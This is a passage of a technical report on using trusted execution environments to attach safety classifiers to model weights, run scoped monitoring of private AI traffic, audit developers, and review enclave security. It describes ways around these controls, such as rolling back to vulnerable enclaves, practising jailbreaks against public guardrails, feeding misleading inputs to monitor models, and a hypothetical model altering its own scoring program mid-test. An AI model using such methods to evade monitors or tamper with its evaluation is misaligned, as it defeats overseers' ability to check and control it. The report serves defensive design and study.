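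If the ministry refuses the update, the old image keeps running until 9:00 on Tuesday. The enclave then requests another 24 hours, but its attestation shows the old measurement, so the request is refused and the model stops. By then, the faulty classifier has stayed in use for 18 hours after the developer withdrew it.

If the ministry installs the update and later restores the old image from a backup, the restored enclave has to request the key again. Its attestation identifies the old image, so the key server does not release the key. This protection requires the developer to remove the old measurement from every list that a key server checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the name "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" for an attack that exploits a measurement left on a list by mistake. Once a customer has used a flaw in the old image to copy out the weights, no later update can get them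 back.

If the ministry disconnects the machine at 9:05 on Monday, the machine receives neither the news about version 1 nor a new permission, so the model runs until 9:00 on Tuesday and then stops. A hospital with a broken network connection would lose its model in the same way.

To avoid this, the enclave could request a renewal every hour once its permission is 12 hours old. An outage of up to 11 hours would then do no harm. But a connected machine would always have at least 12 hours left when the developer withdrew approval, so a bad classifier would stay in use for longer on average. The program could stop as soon as it received a refusal, but a customer that wanted to keep it running could block the message.

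The customer might also interfere with the clock. A virtual machine often gets the time from its host, and a host that kept reporting the same time could make the permission last indefinitely. The enclave needs a timer that the host can't slow down or reset. The timer also has to keep counting while the machine is paused, or the customer could save the remaining hours and use them weeks later.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. The key server could stay offline even with daily renewals, because an enclave that already has the weights needs only a new permission. The developer could use a second, online server to sign permissions, without storing any decryption keys on it. An attacker who took over that server could keep outdated enclaves running, but couldn't use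 it to decrypt the weights.

Classified networks are harder, because they may have no outside connection. Somebody could carry the enclave's challenge out on a disk and bring the reply back, or the developer could grant permissions that last for weeks. A government may also dislike leases, because they let a company, possibly a foreign one, switch off a government system within a day. A 30-day lease would give the government time to find a replacement, but it could also leave a classifier with a known flaw in use for 30 days.

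Frequent updates also create work for the customer, who must review each new image. To reduce this work, the measured program can accept any classifier file the developer has signed, with each permission specifying the oldest version allowed. The customer then runs classifiers it hasn't examined. If the surrounding code lets a classifier only allow or block requests, a bad classifier could block too many but would have no direct way to send prompts to the developer.

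### Proving to users that a guardrail ran

Key release assures the developer that its classifier is in place. People who receive the model's replies may want similar assurance, especially when an unfamiliar company has built an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) and advertises its safety filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the agent's operator to prove that a named guardrail ran before the agent replied.

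An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures both as the enclave starts. The operator then loads its private agent, including the system prompt, as secret data. The only language model available to the agent is a local proxy inside the enclave, so every input, tool call and output passes through the guardrail. For a prompt *x* and a reply *r*, the enclave computes

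*d = H(x, r)*

and the hardware signs *d* together with the measurement. The user then checks the signature, the hash and the measurement, much as in Attestable Audits.

Jin and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer people on platforms such as Telegram. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. The trials didn't test whether someone could break into the enclave or trick the guardrail.

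The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25 to 38% slower. The paper gives an average of 34%, but the four results in its table average about 30%. Producing an attestation added a tenth of a second, and checking one took about five milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the agent. The difference was mainly due to the Nitro enclave's memory requirements.

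In this prototype, GPT-5.1 wrote the replies and Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, judged them. Both ran outside the enclave, and the agent reached them through APIs. The attestation could show that the approved code had called Llama Guard and handled its verdict correctly, but the user still had to trust the API provider to run the real Llama Guard. A developer that ships its model to a customer should avoid this by running the classifier inside the enclave.

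The version that lets the agent offer attestations in chat also leaves the prompt out of the signed data, so a signed reply that begins with "No" is weak evidence unless someone can prove which question it answered.

Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in the test, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Every unsafe example it missed could still have come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They add that a dishonest operator can practise jailbreaks on the guardrail, since its code is public. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail altogether, so they suggest letting the operator load only prompts that can't execute.

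An operator can also run its agent without the guardrail and send replies without proofs, so the method helps only users who insist on a proof. Key release is stricter because the weights stay encrypted unless the classifier is present. A developer could combine the two methods by having the key server release the decryption key only to an approved image, which would also attest to each reply so that users could check it.

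### Products that protect weights and products that attest to safeguards

Most of the commercial work deals with theft of model weights. In March, Corvex (2026) announced early availability of Secure Model Weights, a product for developers that run models on other companies' GPUs. The product relies on attested key release. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes research with Tinfoil on shipping proprietary weights inside encrypted container images.

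NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* presents a reference design for running proprietary models on machines that customers operate. The design protects the weights from the customer's administrators and the customer's data from the model's owner. NVIDIA excludes application flaws from these protections, and a routing gap that let requests bypass a classifier would be such a flaw.

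A developer could add classifiers to the approved software in any of these systems, but it would have to build and check that part itself.

OPAQUE's products for agents come closer to attesting a safeguard. In June, OPAQUE (2026) announced a platform that issues a signed receipt for every action an agent takes under its policies, including on a customer's premises. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a common format for hardware-backed records of which software ran, which policies governed it and which tools the agent used. Both descriptions are the vendor's own. The policies mostly concern what an agent may do and which data it may use, so a record would cover a misuse classifier only if someone had written one into the policy.

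| System | What it protects or proves | Does it attest to a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Corvex Secure Model Weights | Weights | No |
| Red Hat and Tinfoil's encrypted images | Weights | No |
| NVIDIA's reference design | Weights and customer data | No |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Weights, under conditions the developer signs | Only if the developer makes one a condition |
| OPAQUE's receipts and TRACE | Which software and policies applied | Only if a policy includes one |
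| Proof-of-Guardrail (prototype) | That a reply followed a named guardrail | Yes |

### What an attached classifier can't prevent

A developer running a model on its own servers can notice an account that keeps probing for weaknesses and suspend it, but a customer's malicious employee can keep trying when the model runs on the customer's machine. If one rephrasing in 1,000 gets past the classifier (an invented rate) and attempts are independent, someone who tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The image could lock itself after too many blocked prompts, but a counter kept in the enclave's memory would reset on restart. The key server would have to store the count, so the developer would learn something about how the customer uses the model.

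The classifier also monitors only one deployment. A user could ask the customer's model for half of a dangerous procedure and get the other half from a public chatbot. Each request might look harmless, and nobody could connect them. A customer could also train its own model on a large number of ordinary replies. That model would lack some of the original's abilities, but it would have no classifier.

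The developer may not learn what its safeguards block, because many customers choose confidential computing so that the developer can't read their data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes one such service, sold by the AI company Cohere. Cohere says that it can't see what customers send to the model, and it plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export the data. Under such terms, a classifier can block a request for a nerve agent without anyone at the developer learning of it. The parties could agree on limited reports, such as a count of blocked prompts, but they would have to build this reporting into the software image before the customer approved it.

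Key release can't attach a safeguard to a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can download the weights and run them on an ordinary machine. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly say in a joint paper, covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once an organisation holds the weights. A single leak puts a proprietary model in the same position. A customer determined to avoid the classifier can also switch to an open model, so the safeguard is most useful while the protected model can do dangerous things that open ones can't.

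## Monitoring private traffic within agreed limits

A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss misuse spread over several, such as steering a model towards a forbidden topic over a long session. To detect this, a developer has to keep conversations and examine them together. But many business customers want zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or replies.

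*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026), a post that accompanies an open-source prototype, gives this conflict as a big reason developers resist zero data retention and generally offer it only to companies they trust. Customers have reason to distrust monitoring too, because they can't see the written description of what the software should flag. Changing only that description can switch the software from searching conversations for bioweapons to searching them for political opinions.

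The post suggests a compromise nicknamed "ZDR-lite". The developer stores the conversations encrypted, and only an enclave can decrypt them. An open-weight language model inside the enclave answers questions of types that both sides have approved.

### A plan with two signatures

The two parties write their agreement as a plan that lists the inputs, steps and outputs. Each step either runs Python code whose exact text both parties sign, or sends a prompt to a named model, with written rules that the step must follow. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the same kind of protocol, in which both parties must sign again to widen the scope.

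Monitoring then works as follows:

1. The customer and the developer sign a plan. It sets the permitted categories of question, the output format and, if they want one, a minimum number of conversations that any statistic must cover.
2. The enclave generates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation. It seals the private key to its own measurement and to that particular chip, so only the same software on the same chip can recover the key after a restart.
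3. As conversations take place, the developer encrypts each log with the public key and stores only the encrypted copy.
4. To run a check, the developer sends the enclave the signed plan, the encrypted logs and a question.
5. The enclave compares the question with the plan. If the question is in scope, the enclave decrypts the logs and the model answers it.
6. A filter written in ordinary code releases the agreed output and nothing else.

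The filter gives the strongest guarantee in the design because it can output only 0 or 1, so it releases at most one bit per run, even if somebody tricks the model. The plan also has to limit the number of runs, or the developer could collect a conversation one bit at a time.

If the key is sealed to one chip and one version of the software, the enclave can't open old logs after a bug fix, because the fix changes its measurement. If the chip fails, nobody can open them. The old version could transfer its key to the new one after both parties have signed the new measurement, but they would have to build this in from the start.

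### From a question to a flag

In the prototype's example, a user called Alice uploads a batch of her chats, and a fictional developer, OpenBrain, may ask only what share is about work and what share is personal. A model first checks OpenBrain's prompt against the published monitoring policy and returns VALID or INVALID. If the prompt is valid, the model sorts the chats. A code filter then searches the result for personal details and applies a minimum group size of three, and a final policy check determines whether OpenBrain receives the counts.

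Suppose Alice uploads 20 chats, of which 14 concern work and 6 are personal. OpenBrain gets both numbers. If the split were 18 and 2, the filter would withhold the result, though OpenBrain could then guess that one group was very small. A minimum group size also doesn't protect against comparisons between runs. If Alice adds one chat and the personal count rises from 6 to 7, OpenBrain knows that the new chat is personal.

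A misuse check could follow the same steps and output a flag. For example, a chemical company's plan might allow one question a week about weapons. The developer asks whether the week's conversations, taken together, suggest an attempt to make a chemical weapon. The question is in scope, so the model reads the decrypted logs and outputs yes, and the filter releases a 1. If the developer instead asks which employees want to join a union, the scope check rejects the question and the model never applies it to the logs.

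A developer who receives a 1 doesn't know which employee or conversation caused it. The plan therefore has to specify what happens next, for example that the enclave sends the relevant conversation to the customer's security team. The plan should also require that a garbled answer from the model be treated as an error. If the filter turned everything except "yes" into 0, the developer couldn't distinguish a broken monitor from one that had found nothing.

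In this example, a language model decides whether a question is in scope, and a cleverly worded question might get past it. The parties could avoid this by listing the exact wording of each permitted question in the plan and using ordinary code to check for a match. The developer would then need new signatures whenever it learned of a new kind of misuse.

The developer stores the encrypted logs, so it may see which ones the enclave fetches. If the enclave fetched only the logs relevant to a question about weapons, the developer could probably infer who had been asking about weapons. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a defence in which the model reads every record in a fixed order, whatever the question. In its tests, an observer who saw which records an ordinary search had opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time, and the full scan reduced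 this to 5%.

However, a full scan is slow, and the paper calls it prohibitive above 100,000 records. Its models took roughly two to three seconds per record, so reading a million conversations one after another would take at least three weeks on a single GPU. Batching several questions into one scan would reduce the time per question.

### Auditing the developer one bit at a time

The same system can monitor the developer instead of its customers. The post proposes that an outside evaluator spend some time inside the company with access to its data and part of its code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already placed someone inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. The evaluator would decide which questions matter, such as whether the company trains on its models' written reasoning, and write a plan for answering each one. The enclave would then run each plan regularly and output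 the result, perhaps as one bit a week.

At that rate, 52 bits a year leave the company. A dishonest evaluator who controlled every answer could leak about eleven letters of text a year, enough for a project's code name but not for a training method.

The evaluator also has to return from time to time to check that each plan is still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions. Finding new questions is hard to automate, because a model in an enclave answers only the questions it receives and may lack the information to answer them. The post gives the example of working out how a company's scheduling software divides its computers between jobs, which could depend on details nobody thought to supply.

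A commenter on the post objected that data submitted by the parties is too easy to tamper with, and preferred an enclave that connects to the data centre and makes many queries itself. This objection is strong when the developer is under audit, because it has a motive to leave out an embarrassing training run. It is weaker for customer traffic, since a developer that wants to find misuse has little reason to hide evidence from its own monitor.

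If the enclave made its own queries, a dishonest developer would have to keep many false answers consistent, but the answers would still come from machines the developer controls. It would help if the training software sent a hash of each log entry to an outside record as it wrote the entry. The developer could then no longer rewrite old entries before an audit, but it could still run software that never reported anything.

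### Wording, appeals and misleading inputs

Two companies can agree on the purpose of a check and still argue for weeks about its prompt, since small changes in wording alter which conversations the model flags. The post compares this to drafting a contract and calls for better tools, something like a shared document editor for plans. Neither side can test a prompt on the other's private data beforehand, so the prototype includes a page for estimating how many false alarms and missed cases different prompts would produce. The parties would need to run these tests on invented or public conversations, and the estimates would be accurate only if those conversations resembled real traffic.

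False alarms will happen. If a developer monitors 1,000 innocent customers every week and the model wrongly flags 1% of them (invented figures), ten customers a week will have to defend themselves. In the post's scheme, a flagged party has a set period in which to appeal, and the enclave processes the appeal using prompts that both sides have signed. The party can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a typo that caused the flag, and rerun the check. Or it can propose a second question to clear up the mistake, such as whether a suspicious name belongs to one of its own products.

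The post is too optimistic in claiming that an appeals process can settle nearly any dispute. It says a wrongly flagged party has evidence to clear itself and a guilty one doesn't, but a novelist who asked about poisons may have nothing in the logs to show that the question was for a book, and a guilty party could invent a plausible product name. The post also concludes that appeals make a more sensitive monitor practical, but every extra false alarm takes up an innocent customer's time.

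Appeals also let a dishonest party practise evasion by making one small change after another until the flag disappears. The post proposes a public ledger that records every rejected question and every appeal, so repeated attempts would stand out. For each successful appeal, a model inside the enclave adds a short note on the correction.

Those few words weaken the output limit because they are free text that anyone can see, written by a model that has read private data. Choosing each entry's explanation from a fixed list of 16 reasons would limit it to four bits and keep the ledger useful.

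The monitored party may also write text meant to mislead the model. This is easier with an open-weight model, because the party can download a copy and experiment in private until something works. The post suggests three defenses. The plan could approve several models and have the enclave pick one at random for each run. Each side could add its own secret filter to look for such text, with read-only access to the data and very little output. The parties could also agree on penalties for getting caught.

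Choosing a model at random helps less than the post claims. An input that fools one model out of four still gets through a quarter of the time, whereas the post states that it would have to fool all of them at once. Running all four and flagging any input that at least one of them detects would be stricter but would cause more false alarms. The secret filters deter attacks because nobody can practise against them, but they bring back the problem of running code that the other side can't read.

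The same commenter suggested a closed model, so that attackers would have no copy to practise on. But a party that doesn't trust the model's maker has to worry about hidden signals. The maker could train the model to raise a false alarm whenever a particular training technique appeared in the data. An appeal would overturn the alarm, but the maker would already have learned that the technique was in use. The commenter thought that a few leaked bits might be acceptable, and proposed a majority vote among five models from auditing companies in five countries, so that three companies would have to collude to raise a false alarm. With attested key release, each company could supply its model without giving anyone the weights.

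### The model as a trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general idea behind all these arrangements. People who don't trust each other often hire somebody neutral, such as an accountant, who sees both sides' secrets and reports only a conclusion. Cryptography can replace the accountant when the parties can state their question as an exact calculation. For questions they can't state that way, such as "does this company protect its customers' data properly?", the researchers, all at Google or Google DeepMind, propose using a language model.

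They call the set-up a trusted capable model environment. It needs three properties:

- **Statelessness.** The model retains nothing from one task to the next.
- **Explicit information flow control.** The parties fix in advance what can enter and leave, and can verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in force.
- **A trustworthy and capable model.** The model can do the task and behaves as the parties expect.

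In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores private data in a dangerous way, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. Both approve a model and a prompt. The model can read the business's code and database but can answer only YES or NO, and both sides are told if it answers YES.

Auditor-in-a-Box keeps the monitor's memory in the encrypted logs, so a stateless model, which starts afresh each time, can still connect messages from different days.

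Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Confidence in a model comes mostly from testing it, whereas a cryptographic proof rests on mathematical assumptions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether proposed colourings of 1,000 random graphs gave any two connected points the same colour. The model was right 83% of the time when it approved a colouring, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. The model is long out of date, so these figures are less useful than the finding that it more often wrote correct code for the same check. That finding suggests leaving exact questions to code and using the model for questions that need judgement.

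The researchers also say that full attestation in an enclave is a reason to choose an open model, but that attackers can use an open model to prepare misleading inputs offline. They suggest a public model could read a developer's secret code inside the enclave and report whether the code breaks any of the user's rules. AVERI could have used something like this in the Gemini pilot, where it had to accept Google code that it couldn't read. Shumailov and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee, since a model can overlook a well-hidden flaw.

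A model in an enclave can still disclose secrets in its answers. In *Trusted Model Environment*, Vasisht Duddu and Xi He gave three small models private documents and let an attacker craft questions about them. Without defenses, two of the models disclosed sensitive details every time, and the third did so 57% of the time. With ordinary questions, the rate was 2% or less.

Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, and added a second model to check each answer and a rewriting step to remove anything sensitive. Word-for-word leaks under attack fell to about 1%. Leaks by paraphrase fell to between 1% and 3%, but this figure is less certain because the same model, Qwen3-8B, both filtered the paraphrases and checked them for leaks. Any leak it misses will get through the filter and also be counted as safe.

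The extra check added 8.6 seconds to answers that took two or three seconds, and each rewrite took another 29.4 seconds. A monitor that releases only a flag can skip most of this checking and rewriting, because a flag is too short to contain a leaked sentence. Audits that need written explanations still require it.

### Safety filters in private assistants

Several companies already run public AI assistants inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) discusses designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil. The user's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, so a safety filter on the company's ordinary servers can detect the volume and timing of traffic but can't read its contents.

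A filter that reads the text therefore has to run on the user's device or inside the protected part. A determined user may be able to remove a filter from their device. Gloria Z outlines the other option, in which every input must pass through safety classifiers and scanners before it reaches the model. Flagged messages go to another private system, which decides how to moderate them under its own published rules, so no employee would have to read the conversation.

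Outsiders need the software to confirm where a filter runs and what it can export. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares private AI services before proposing its own, reports that Apple publishes its server images but only part of the source code and build process. Google publishes neither the code nor the finished programs for its Private AI Compute service, so outsiders can't inspect either to check whether Google filters inside the protected part. The comparison doesn't cover WhatsApp, and none of its seven criteria concerns misuse monitoring.

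Two of those criteria make monitoring across conversations harder. A good private service erases each request after answering it and hides who sent it. Apple hides the sender by routing traffic through another company. *OpenPcc* gives Apple and Google full marks on both criteria. A filter inside such a service can read the messages that arrive with the current request, but it has no record of earlier requests and couldn't tell whether they came from the same person.

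A service that wanted to catch misuse spread over several days would have to store encrypted logs and attach a stable pseudonym to each user. It could let only the enclave read the pseudonyms, so the model could connect a person's conversations but the company couldn't. Users would lose some privacy, because a successful attack on the enclave would expose months of their conversations instead of the few in memory at the time.

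### What a running monitor doesn't rule out

Auditor-in-a-Box distinguishes a positive commitment, which is proof that something is happening, from a negative commitment, which is proof that nothing else is happening. An attested monitor provides only a positive commitment. Even if a customer verifies that an enclave searches the customer's logs only for weapons, the developer could use another program on another machine to search the same conversations for business secrets. The attestation would still be valid because it covers only the software in the enclave.

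ZDR-lite is vulnerable to this problem at step 3. The developer's ordinary servers encrypt the logs, so they have the plain text first and could keep a copy. The customer has to trust the developer's promise to delete it, much as under zero data retention. Running the main model in an enclave too would solve this, because the enclave could encrypt each log before any data left the enclave. This adds cost, but several companies already sell such services.

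According to the post, an evaluator with access to the whole system supplies the negative commitment in audits of a developer, but this is true at most on the day of the visit. The company could start an undeclared training run a week later, and the weekly bit would still cover only the declared ones. More frequent visits would shorten the time such a run could go unnoticed.

Gloria Z considers the same problem for an international treaty on AI. She wrote her analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. She argues that society can protect privacy and prevent misuse at the same time, because rules can apply to how a system handles data without anyone reading the data.

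Her conditions are demanding, though. The measurement must cover every setting that affects the model's behaviour, and reviewers of real systems have found that it often doesn't. The measured code must enforce the agreed policy, and outsiders must be able to check both the software and the hardware. An inspector also needs to know that a company's declarations about its computers are complete.

She finds "the gaping hole in this plan" in that last condition. The host can start a second virtual machine beside the monitored one, with a different model or no monitor. The isolation between enclaves that protects customers also prevents the monitored machine from detecting the second one. Requiring every chip to attest that it runs approved software doesn't solve this if each attestation covers only one of the chip's virtual machines.

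To estimate how much a small gap could matter, she considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, where 1% of the capacity goes undeclared. That 1% does 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Inspectors could look for the missing capacity by measuring electricity use and network traffic, or by repeating randomly chosen jobs to see whether they needed as much computing as the company declared. They could also give a GPU a calculation that it can finish by the deadline only if the declared model is in its memory. Gloria Z expects these checks to be harder to evade in combination than individually, but says no settled design exists. Detailed measurements can leak private data, because some attacks on enclaves read a processor's performance counters.

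*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such combination. Devices on the network cables record traffic, and the inspector receives only signed hashes of the records. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company must enter the matching records into a secure environment that reports in an agreed format. If 1% of the records conceal undeclared work and the environment's check always detects it, 300 random picks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

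Gloria Z's biggest remaining doubt is about the hardware vendors, because every attestation depends on their signing keys. A government might be able to force a vendor in its own country to forge attestations. She still favours building on commercial products, because companies that sell private AI have to solve many of the same problems for their customers. But these companies have little commercial reason to defend against a government that owns the data centre. Random checks on the declared cables also can't find a copy of the model running in an undeclared building.

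## Security reviews and attacks on enclaves

Every arrangement described so far assumes that the enclave works as advertised. Companies that run enclaves have paid security firms to check this, and academic researchers have tried to break the hardware's protections. The firms mostly found mistakes that a software update could fix, but the academics found weaknesses in the chips, and the vendors don't plan to fix the most recent ones.

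### Two paid reviews

Both reviews below cover private AI assistants, which use many of the same parts as an enclave for evaluations, including attestation checks, accelerators and a transparency log.

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses a language model to summarise messages that Meta isn't supposed to be able to read. Hess, Hussain and colleagues describe the review in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025). They had access to the source code and the deployed machines, and they treated Meta's employees as possible attackers.

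Google hired another company, NCC Group, to review Private AI Compute, which runs AI requests from people's phones on Google's TPU chips. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, summarises longer reports that remain private.

| | WhatsApp Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
| Main work | February 2025 | April to September 2025 |
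| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days checking fixes | 100 person-days, including 15 on the public summary |
| High-severity findings | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 4 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Fixes | 16 complete, 4 partial, 8 not made | Google was working on them; no published check |
| Left out | Physical attacks, AMD and NVIDIA firmware, third-party services | AMD-based enclave platform, phone apps |

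Google's shorter list of findings doesn't show that its system is safer, because the two firms use different severity scales and NCC Group's review left out the AMD-based enclave platform, the layer where Trail of Bits found some of WhatsApp's worst problems.

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or that it kept them afterwards. Meta completely fixed six of the eight high-severity problems before launch. The other two were harder to fix. Outsiders still can't rebuild the enclave's software from source, and a user's phone can't fully confirm that the processor it is communicating with belongs to Meta.

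The firm also lists a problem with how Meta computes hashes of private files as resolved in its summary but unresolved in its detailed table. A similar mistake could affect evaluations that hash a model's weights. As Gloria Z points out, a hashing scheme that doesn't fully specify the order of the values could give two different models the same hash.

NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's system too, in its *Public Report* (2025). The two firms listed 49 findings between them, according to heise online's *Writing Help*, though some may overlap.

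Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's system protects user data well "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to" expose it. Google designs the TPUs, and an internal Google system checks the attestations and determines which machines the other servers trust. This arrangement protects users strongly against a dishonest employee but much less against the company's management. The Gemini pilot had a similar weakness because Google's services verified the attestation. At the time of the review, only auditors with access to Google's internal systems could check which software Private AI Compute was running.

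### Settings that load after the measurement

In one of the most serious WhatsApp findings, the hardware measured the enclave's software image at launch but not the disk from which the enclave then read its configuration files. The host supplied that disk, so a Meta employee with access to the host could have changed a setting to make the enclave load an extra program, which could have copied out every message. Users' phones would still have received a valid attestation because the image hadn't changed.

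WhatsApp's measurement also left out the tables that describe a virtual machine's hardware to its operating system. The host supplies these tables, and Hess and colleagues confirmed that a malicious host could use them to write to the enclave's memory.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* recommends as a general rule that developers either measure everything an enclave loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta now includes the tables' expected hash in the measurement. It treats settings as potentially hostile, accepting only those on a fixed list and only with short, plain values.

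Google's system may have a similar gap. Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell whether some of its programs rely on configuration packages that the transparency log doesn't track.

Evaluations have many such settings, and some can change the result without any malicious code. Suppose a test program reads from an unmeasured file how many attempts a model gets at each task. A model with an independent 20% chance of success per attempt will solve about 89% of the tasks with ten attempts at each (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), but only 20% with one. A host that changes the 10 to a 1 can therefore make a dangerous model look much less capable without causing any hash mismatch.

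The test program should put its settings in the signed result, where the evaluator can read them. Checking that the setting is short and plain wouldn't help here, because "1" is a valid value.

A model's weights file can also bring unmeasured code into an enclave. WhatsApp's enclaves originally loaded models from a Python file format that can contain executable code. Code hidden in a secret weights file would run inside the enclave without any outsider having read it, which undermines the use of a generic loader that outsiders can read. Meta switched to software that doesn't load models from that format, and an evaluator should insist on the same.

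### Changes a launch measurement can't detect

A launch measurement also stays the same if the model being tested rewrites the software that tests it, although Trask and colleagues speculated that this hash would change.

In the Gemini pilots, the model only received prompts and returned text, so it had little opportunity to tamper. The danger is greater when a model can run commands for hours and might find a flaw in its sandbox. Gloria Z explains that an attacker that takes over a running enclave's kernel can modify programs, swap the libraries they use or change their configuration files.

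An attacker inside the enclave might also be able to falsify later attestations. Hess and colleagues reviewed a proposal by Meta to run each application in its own container and have a program in the surrounding virtual machine measure the containers. They warned that an application that broke out of its container could put false container measurements into reports that the hardware would still sign.

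Tinfoil's design extends the launch measurement to cover more of the startup process. A small boot program enforces a measured configuration file, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the report. Detecting a change made two hours into a test would still require continuous measurement.

The measuring program has to be out of the model's reach. AMD's processors support several privilege levels within one virtual machine, so a small supervisor at the highest level could check the operating system below it. Hess and colleagues recommended one such supervisor, COCONUT-SVSM, for measuring WhatsApp's startup. It would need to be adapted to repeat the checks during a run.

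The supervisor would add each new measurement to a record that the software below it can't rewrite. The evaluator would have to request fresh reports throughout the test, each with a new random number, and compare each report with a list of permitted states. An attestation can't stop the model by itself, so the supervisor would need authority to stop it when a check failed, or the evaluator would have to stop sending it tasks.

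Periodic checks can miss brief changes. If the supervisor checks once a minute and the model alters the scoring program for five seconds at a random moment, the chance of detection is about 8% (5 ÷ 60). Checking every program just before it runs would help, but some changes affect only data. A score table is supposed to change during a test, so the supervisor can't compare its hash with a known good value. If a model changed its own score from 9 to 3, every program would still have the right hash. It would be safer to score a transcript of the test in a second enclave that the model can't access.

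### Checks that WhatsApp's software skipped

An attestation is useful only if the software receiving it checks it properly. WhatsApp's app had two flaws in its checks, both of which Meta fixed. The app didn't require a fresh attestation, so an attacker who stole an enclave's key once could have impersonated that enclave indefinitely. It also relied on the firmware's own report of its security updates instead of checking AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as up to date.

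The enclaves also switched on the GPUs' confidential mode without checking the GPUs' attestations. A malicious device could have posed as a protected GPU and recorded the data. Meta added the check but postponed checking for revoked certificates. OPAQUE's conformance tests for key brokers have a similar gap.

Another check did run, but the main service started even when that check failed. Anderson and colleagues found a similar weakness in Google's open-source library for secure connections, where one function reports success even if no attestation has succeeded. This shouldn't happen in normal use, but a bug elsewhere could trigger it. Trail of Bits thinks testing with bad inputs and broken components would have caught many of WhatsApp's problems. An evaluator should test its own software in the same way before sending any secret questions.

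WhatsApp's transparency log also depends heavily on Cloudflare, the company that maintains it. The log doesn't cryptographically link each entry to the previous one, so Cloudflare and Meta could rewrite its history together. Meta left adding these links for a future version.

### Physical attacks published in late 2025

Trail of Bits didn't test physical attacks. Academic teams published three such attacks in autumn 2025. All three require the attacker to have direct access to the server and to place a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

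The first two attacks were WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Their interposers cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). WireTap reads protected memory, and Battering RAM can also change it. Intel acknowledges that both can be used against the keys that sign attestations for its SGX enclaves. The attacks on Intel hardware applied to third-generation Xeon servers, which are older than the machines that typically run confidential GPUs.

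The third attack, *TEE.fail*, works on newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The researchers extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. An intruder in a data centre might find it difficult to gain that control, but a dishonest host already has it.

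Hess and colleagues advised Meta to use AMD's Genoa processors or newer ones, because nobody had published a cheap voltage attack on them, and to require a feature called Ciphertext Hiding where possible. About two months after their final report, *TEE.fail* defeated AMD machines that had this feature. The feature still helps against a host that attacks only through software, the threat AMD designed it for.

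The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking into the GPU. Using keys stolen from the CPU, they ran AI workloads with no enclave protection and still passed the checks. The customer relies on the CPU enclave to establish that the GPU is protecting the customer's work, so a genuine GPU report no longer proves this once an attacker can fake the CPU's report. An evaluator repeating the AILuminate pilot, which used an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA GPU, would need to consider this attack.

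Intel and AMD published advisories, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reports that neither plans to release a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The researchers trace the problem to the way both companies' chips encrypt memory, so a full fix would probably need new hardware.

Confidential computing's threat model has always excluded physical attacks, so the vendors aren't going back on an earlier promise. But a customer that wants to keep secrets from a machine's owner can't exclude these attacks, because the owner has physical access to the machine.

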